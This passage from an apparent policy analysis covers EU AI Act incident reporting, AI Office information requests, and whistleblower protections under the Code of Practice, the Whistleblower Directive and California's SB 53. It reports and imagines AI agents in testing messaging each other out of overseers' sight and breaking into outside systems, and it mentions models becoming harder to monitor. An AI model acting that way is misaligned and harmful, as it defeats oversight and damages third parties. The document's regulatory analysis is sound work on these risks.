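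A released model could also bring its unreleased relatives within the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A company that had released one version would then also be responsible for a more capable internal version from the same run. The two readings would work out roughly like this:

| Model involved in the incident | Duty to report on the narrow reading | Duty to report on the Commission's reading |
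|---|---|---|
| A model already on the EU market | Yes | Yes |
| An internal version from the same pre-training run | Probably not | Yes |
| A new model that the company plans to release | No | Probably |
| A new model that the company will never release | No | Unclear, though Andrš thinks the Act may apply |

The last two rows show a practical problem, because five days after a break-in a company may not know whether it will ever release the model responsible. It might delay the release for a year, release a modified version or abandon the model because of the break-in. A short reporting deadline makes little sense if the duty to report depends on a decision the company hasn't made yet.

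The narrow reading would also perversely exempt companies' most capable models from incident reporting while they are in testing, and companies tend to have stronger models in testing than on sale. A company would have to report a serious incident caused by last year's product, but not one caused by a stronger model still in testing, even if the victim suffered the same harm.

A research exemption makes sense because without one, a university or small company could face rules meant for finished products every time it tried out an idea. But a duty to report experiments that seriously harm outsiders would apply only after something had gone badly wrong. It doesn't stop anyone from doing research, and it is a small burden compared with the Act's other requirements.

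On the wording alone, the companies probably have the better case when the model is unrelated to anything on the market, but the Commission has the better case when a released model, or a close relative of one, took part. Neither side can be confident until a court decides, though the Commission could ask Signatories to report such incidents anyway. For a lasting solution, the EU would have to amend the Act to require reporting of serious harm caused during development. According to Huxiu, Illinois's AI safety law already names development as a trigger, although its main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

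#### What the AI Office could do about an unreleased model

Even if the Act applies, some of the AI Office's strongest powers don't fit these incidents well. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a company can't withdraw from the market a model it never sold. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a company could claim to have shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit thought regulators should clarify which safeguards they can demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. Such safeguards would be more useful than a recall because they would apply to how a company tests its next model.

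The duties in Article 55 already applied in May and July, but the AI Office couldn't impose fines until 2 August. A company could argue that a fine for an earlier breach would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case for a fine if a company should have reported an incident and still hadn't done so after 2 August, because that failure would have continued after fines became possible.

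Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but that the Commission must give it the political backing, money and expertise to act immediately.

### The AI Office's requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after it received them. According to Mätzler, the Office called its first demand a "Simple request for information" and added questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients. Virkkunen confirmed the requests that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported that they also covered copyright.

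Virkkunen gave more detail on 9 October in a speech to the AI Act's scientific panel. According to Constantin, the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered three topics. One was security, including whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the other two were external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models.

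The topics suggest that officials were looking at more than the summer's break-ins. Very little is public about whether companies are meeting their duty to use outside evaluators, and the question about external evaluation should help officials find out. The answers would be more useful if the AI Office published a summary, for example of how many days evaluators typically get.

Virkkunen didn't name any companies in Dublin, but the AI Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Euronews reported that both had already provided documents voluntarily and that the office had judged these insufficient. The accounts differ slightly on dates. Stanciuc puts the requests about the break-ins in October, as does dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), while the general requests went out in August. Most likely the office sent at least two rounds of questions, first general ones to the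 whole industry and then specific ones to these two companies.

By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
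- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The first question is the most revealing, because six months after the RubyGems incident and four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the AI Office was still asking how many incidents there had been. Formal reports under the Code would also have at least partly answered the second and third questions, because a company must identify in its first report who was harmed and what it has done about it. The reports would not have covered incidents that the companies considered too minor to report, so the AI Office would have needed to ask about those anyway.

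Virkkunen's department had sounded tougher in public. At a briefing on 11 September, the day the researchers published their account of RubyGems, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order", as Cornelißen reports. Regnier added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. When Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development that month, a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards.

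Critics want faster action. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act, according to Soares. In November, three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, backed by two members of the European Parliament. They asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations.

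The AI Office's caution has some merit. Its first case will probably end up in court, where a rushed decision based on a contested reading of the research exemption could fail and weaken every later case. But most of the facts the office asked for are in the companies' own records, and it could have set a firm deadline for handing them over without settling the whole legal dispute.

Stanciuc writes that, on 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, as early as that month or possibly in January. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory relies on the duty to assess risks arising from development, so it could succeed even if the incidents weren't reportable. Publicly, however, the Commission's spokesperson said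 that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

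## Protection for staff who raise concerns

Measure 8.3 of the Code's safety chapter requires companies to promote "a healthy risk culture". It mentions whistleblower protection only as an example of what such a culture might include. Binding protection comes mainly from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act only since August 2026.

Staff often learn of a danger before outsiders can. When OpenAI's team reportedly noticed unusual messages between agents in May 2026, only people at the company could have warned the AI Office before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

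### What Measure 8.3 requires

A company has to promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people who manage systemic risk "take a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Samwald and colleagues give seven examples of indicators of a healthy culture:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the Framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
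3. Risk staff have the incentives and independence to assess models without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the Framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for instance on its website.
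7. The company doesn't retaliate against people who disclose information about systemic risks.

The list ends with "and/or", so a company doesn't have to show all seven. It could skip the yearly notice and point to good survey results instead. The seventh, on retaliation, would be much harder to skip, because a company that fired an engineer for warning the AI Office could hardly claim that its staff are free to challenge decisions. Retaliation would therefore be strong evidence of a breach, but wouldn't automatically be one. Even if the AI Office found a breach, the engineer wouldn't get her job back under the Code.

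### Who can speak, about what and to whom

The seventh example protects "any person" who discloses information acquired through work for the company. This goes beyond current employees and could include contractors, former employees, and perhaps outside evaluators whom the company hired to test a model.

The Code rules out retaliation "in any form", including dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment. Threats to a former employee's equity should count too. The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI used to make departing employees promise in writing not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public in 2024.

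The information must concern systemic risks from the company's models. It doesn't have to reveal a breach of the law, so an engineer could report a practice that is legal but dangerous. The text doesn't cover fraud, harassment or copyright infringement unless they relate to a systemic risk.

The person must also have "reasonable grounds to believe its veracity", which concerns whether the information is true, not whether the risk is unacceptable. An engineer who has seen logs of agents messaging each other meets this test even if experts later decide the messages were harmless, but someone who repeats a rumour about another team might not.

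The wording is less clear about publication, but the more natural reading is that it protects publication too. It covers a person "publishing or providing information", and the words "to competent authorities" come later in the sentence. Nobody publishes information to an authority, so those words more naturally apply only to "providing". A company could still argue that they apply to both verbs, so that only disclosures to officials count.

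The biggest omission is protection for internal warnings. The seventh example doesn't mention employees who tell only a manager, which is how most start. The second, fourth and fifth examples encourage internal reporting, but none expressly rules out punishing employees for it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, gives US figures in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The whistleblower had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and in 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. These figures suggest that a rule covering only outside disclosures would miss most retaliation. They don't prove that internal reporting is riskier, because they describe different groups and most people report internally first anyway.

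### From a commitment to an example

The March 2025 draft treated non-retaliation as a commitment of its own, separate from the one on risk culture. The final Code made it an example, although it also widened the text in some ways:

| | *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Commitment II.13 | One of seven examples in Measure 8.3 |
| **Who has protection** | "Any worker" | "Any person" with information from work for the company |
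| **Where they can take it** | The AI Office or, as appropriate, national authorities | Competent authorities and, on the natural reading, the public |
| **Required belief** | None stated | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true |
| **What the company tells workers each year** | That an AI Office mailbox exists for such reports, if there is one | What its own whistleblower policy is (also only an example) |

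The protection's loss of status as a specific commitment matters more than its wider wording. Under the March draft, a company that punished a worker for going to the AI Office would have broken that commitment. The final text instead requires officials to show that the company's culture as a whole falls short, or at least that the retaliation proves it does.

The change to the yearly notice also had a drawback that was easy to overlook before the AI Office set up its whistleblower channel. The March wording would now require every Signatory to remind its workers of that channel once a year. Under the final example, a company can circulate its own policy instead, even if that policy does not mention the AI Office.

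The Chairs didn't explain why they demoted the commitment. The most likely reason is that they expected binding law to protect staff, since a recital to the final chapter leaves companies' obligations under the Whistleblower Directive unchanged. Article 55 doesn't mention whistleblowers, so critics could easily object that a separate commitment took the Code beyond the Act. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, but that doesn't show that they lobbied against this commitment.

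Official guidance has concentrated on other parts of Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU's Publications Office released on 28 October, interprets all three of the commitment's measures but covers Measure 8.3 in less depth than Measure 8.1, which deals with who is responsible for which risks. It recommends priorities for each measure but has a detailed checklist only for 8.1, on the grounds that companies need clarification most there. This is understandable because Measure 8.1 describes a complicated management structure, but a checklist would be useful for Measure 8.3 too, since a company can read its seven examples and still not know whether it has to do any particular one.

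### The Whistleblower Directive

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. Article 87 of the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Each member state implements the Directive through its own law, so an employee in Dublin would rely on Irish law in an Irish court.

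Protection for reports about the AI Act started on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Companies' duties under Article 55 had begun to apply a year earlier. BABL AI's *EU Launches Secure Whistleblower Tool to Report Suspected AI Act Violations* explains that whistleblowers had to rely on anonymity until the protection started, unless their report also concerned a subject the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data privacy. Anyone in the EU who had reported the unusual messages in May 2026 would have been in that position. Both accounts predate the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, so an employee whose case depends on the exact date should check it with a lawyer.

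The Directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and several other groups. They can use three routes:

- **Internal reporting.** Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on its substance within three months of that.
- **External reporting.** The whistleblower can go to a national authority or an EU body such as the AI Office, without telling the company first.
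- **Public disclosure.** The law protects this only in limited circumstances. The whistleblower may have reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action in time, or have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority would be no use because, for example, someone might destroy the evidence.

These protections are much stronger than anything in the Code. If a whistleblower suffers harm at work after making a report, the court presumes it was retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise. The company also can't successfully sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. This is important in an industry where so much information is a trade secret.

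The Code offers broader protection than the Directive on only one of the three routes, public disclosure, because its wording attaches none of the Directive's conditions to publication. An employee who went straight to a newspaper might therefore be covered by the Code but not by the Directive. She would be unwise to rely on the Code's protection, since only the Directive gives her rights she can enforce herself.

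#### Dangers that break no law

The Directive covers reports of breaches, but not of dangers that break no rule. This could be a serious gap in AI, where the law often leaves companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a company's Framework sets a weak limit for cyberattack risk, and the company releases a model just below it. An employee may reasonably think the release is reckless, but she may not be able to name a rule it breaks.

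Two provisions of the Directive narrow this gap. Its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it isn't strictly unlawful. The Directive also protects a whistleblower who is wrong about the law, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe that her report was within its scope. Because Article 55 broadly requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks, she can usually make a reasonable argument that a dangerous practice violates it. But few employees will want to risk their careers on that argument, and more would probably come forward if the rules plainly covered serious dangers.

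### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool in late November 2025 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, 2025). People with a professional connection to a provider can use it to report "harmful practices or other violations" of the AI Act (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026).

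Whistleblowers can write anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. They then get access to a secure inbox, where they can follow the progress of their report and answer questions without revealing who they are. The inbox is probably the tool's most useful feature, because officials will rarely understand a technical report completely at first reading, and they can't send questions to the author of an anonymous letter.

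Employees don't have to give their names when they report a concern. Members of the public can use a separate complaint tool, but they have to identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

The Commission's page on the whistleblower tool gives no deadline for a reply and no figures on use. The Directive's three-month limit is written for companies and national authorities, so the AI Office could in principle take longer. The Office could easily publish how many reports it receives each year and how many led it to question a company. These figures would reveal nothing about individual whistleblowers and would let staff judge whether reporting is worth the risk.

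### California's SB 53

Most of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, so Californian law protects many of the people who know the most about their models. The main statute is SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that it applies to developers who have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

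According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), SB 53 protects reports of violations of the law itself and of specific and substantial dangers to the public. Violations include a major developer's breaches of its own safety framework, because the law requires such developers to publish a framework and follow it (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, for example, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. An employee with evidence for such an accusation could report it as a violation of state law. In the EU, the employee would have to argue that breaking the company's Framework also infringed the AI Act.

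The second kind covers dangers that break no law, which is an advantage over the Directive. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, and Fortune puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might well fall below that threshold.

| | Measure 8.3, seventh example | Whistleblower Directive | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Anyone with information from work for the company | Current and former staff, contractors, shareholders and others | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
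| **Subject of the report** | Systemic risks | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws | Violations of SB 53, and specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk |
| **Internal reports** | Not mentioned | Protected | Protected, to people with the right authority |
| **Publication** | Probably included | Protected in limited circumstances | Not protected |
| **Can the whistleblower sue?** | No | Yes, under national law | Yes |

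SB 53's main weakness is its narrow definition of a covered employee. A product engineer who discovers a danger may have no protection because safety isn't part of her job. But the law is stricter than the Directive about internal procedures at large companies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists requirements for monthly updates to the whistleblower, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and a yearly notice to employees about their rights.

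SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What companies have published

Since July 2025, AIWI has been asking six AI companies to publish their whistleblower policies. Microsoft and Amazon, which have both signed the Code, aren't among the six.

| Company | Signed the safety chapter? | Whistleblower policy |
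|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Published in October 2024, revised in January 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Partly published in December 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | Not published as of January 2026 |
| xAI | Yes | Not published as of January 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Not published as of December 2025 |
| Meta | No | Not published as of January 2026 |

Measure 8.3 doesn't require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, since it mentions publication only as an example within an example. xAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it had a policy but kept it private. Its staff may know exactly what the policy contains, but outsiders can't check it, and job candidates can't read it before accepting an offer. Companies also have little reason to keep these policies secret, because instructions for reporting a concern shouldn't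 contain trade secrets. Even so, according to The Information, one unnamed company answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, which it defines as having a reasonable belief. Staff can report anonymously and can go to an outside authority without telling the company. The policy also covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if no law is broken.

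AIWI considers the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company and found that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It also noted that the policy has no appeals process and that employees may not be able to enforce the ban on retaliation beyond their existing legal rights.

OpenAI's policy handles safety concerns less rigorously than misconduct. AIWI welcomed OpenAI's promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but both promises appear in the section on misconduct. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this check isn't a formal investigation and has no deadline. An employee who thinks the right people are making a terrible decision may therefore get nothing more than a reply. OpenAI treats intentional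 violations of a safety policy as misconduct, so an employee who can identify one would do better to report that.

The policy also gives European staff little help in finding the AI Office. It names the California Attorney General's hotline and several Irish bodies, including the Data Protection Commission and the central bank, but for the EU as a whole it mentions only "competent national or EU authorities". Timing may explain the omission, since OpenAI issued this version about seven weeks after the AI Office launched its tool, but OpenAI could fix it by adding one sentence.

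#### Anthropic and the others

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework. AIWI reports that staff can use an anonymous reporting service, and that research partners and evaluators seem to have access too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or, if they concern that officer, to Anthropic's president. The officer understands the subject but also oversees the safety framework that the company may have broken. A non-executive board member would be a better recipient for serious cases. Anthropic has also committed to monitoring whether its whistleblowing policy works, which AIWI calls a first for a leading AI company.

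*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and gave eight of them 10% or less for risk culture. Scores for encouraging staff to speak up varied widely. xAI got 75%, partly because it promised to protect people who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI got 25%, on the grounds that it didn't commit to non-retaliation. That claim is out of date at best, since OpenAI's current policy explicitly bans retaliation and AIWI found an explicit ban in the 2024 version too. xAI's score also has to be read with care, because a sentence in a framework is much less useful to an employee than a full policy.

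Hardly anyone outside the companies knows whether these policies work. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many of the insiders interviewed didn't know or understand their employer's reporting system, and that one expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it. AIWI gives no numbers, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be unusually worried. The surveys in the Code's fourth example would be better evidence if companies published the results.

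### A warning from Dublin and one from San Francisco

Suppose a Signatory with the same policy as OpenAI is testing a new model. On Monday 1 March 2027, two of its engineers, one in Dublin and one in San Francisco, notice that agents the company meant to keep apart are leaving each other messages. The head of research knows and decides to continue the test. On 12 April, the agents break into another company's systems.

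Both engineers could start with the internal channel. The compliance team would ask whether the right person had made the decision with enough information. The head of research had the authority and the logs, so the team might close the matter within days. If it didn't, the company would have until 8 June, eight weeks after the attack, to respond to the engineer in Dublin under the Directive.

Both could also use the AI Office's tool on 1 March, since the Commission's description doesn't limit it to people in the EU. But if the company finds out and fires them, what happens next is very different for each.

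The engineer in Dublin has a good case under the Directive. She can argue that the company breached Article 55 by failing to mitigate a risk arising from development. The company would reply that the Act exempts research on unreleased models, but she only needs reasonable grounds to believe that her report concerned a breach. The Commission's view that the Act covers a model's whole lifecycle should give her those grounds. Irish law may help her further, because OpenAI's policy lists "actions endangering health, safety, or the environment" among the wrongdoings it covers.

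The engineer in San Francisco probably can't use the Directive, because it applies through the laws of member states and her job is in California. Under SB 53, she would first have to show that her work includes responsibility for critical safety risks. Odd messages in a test are unlikely to count as a specific danger of catastrophe, so her best argument would be that the company had broken its published framework. If the framework doesn't mention agents communicating without permission, she may have no protection under SB 53.

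The Code applies to both of them because "any person" has no geographical limit. The AI Office could ask the company why it had dismissed an engineer who reported a systemic risk, and could treat a bad answer as evidence of a poor risk culture. For the engineer in San Francisco, this might be the only European protection available, and it would depend on officials choosing to act.

Neither could safely go to the press in March. The engineer in Dublin would have to show an imminent or manifest danger, which is hard with only a few strange messages as evidence. Her case would be much stronger if the agents had already started probing an outside system. SB 53 wouldn't protect the other, because it doesn't cover disclosures to journalists.

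Anonymity would help both engineers, but perhaps not for long. If only six people had seen the messages, the company would know roughly where to look once the AI Office asked a pointed question. Officials could reduce this risk by asking several companies the same question at once, as they did with their first requests for information in August 2026. The Directive also protects anonymous whistleblowers who are later identified, but that helps only the engineer in Dublin.
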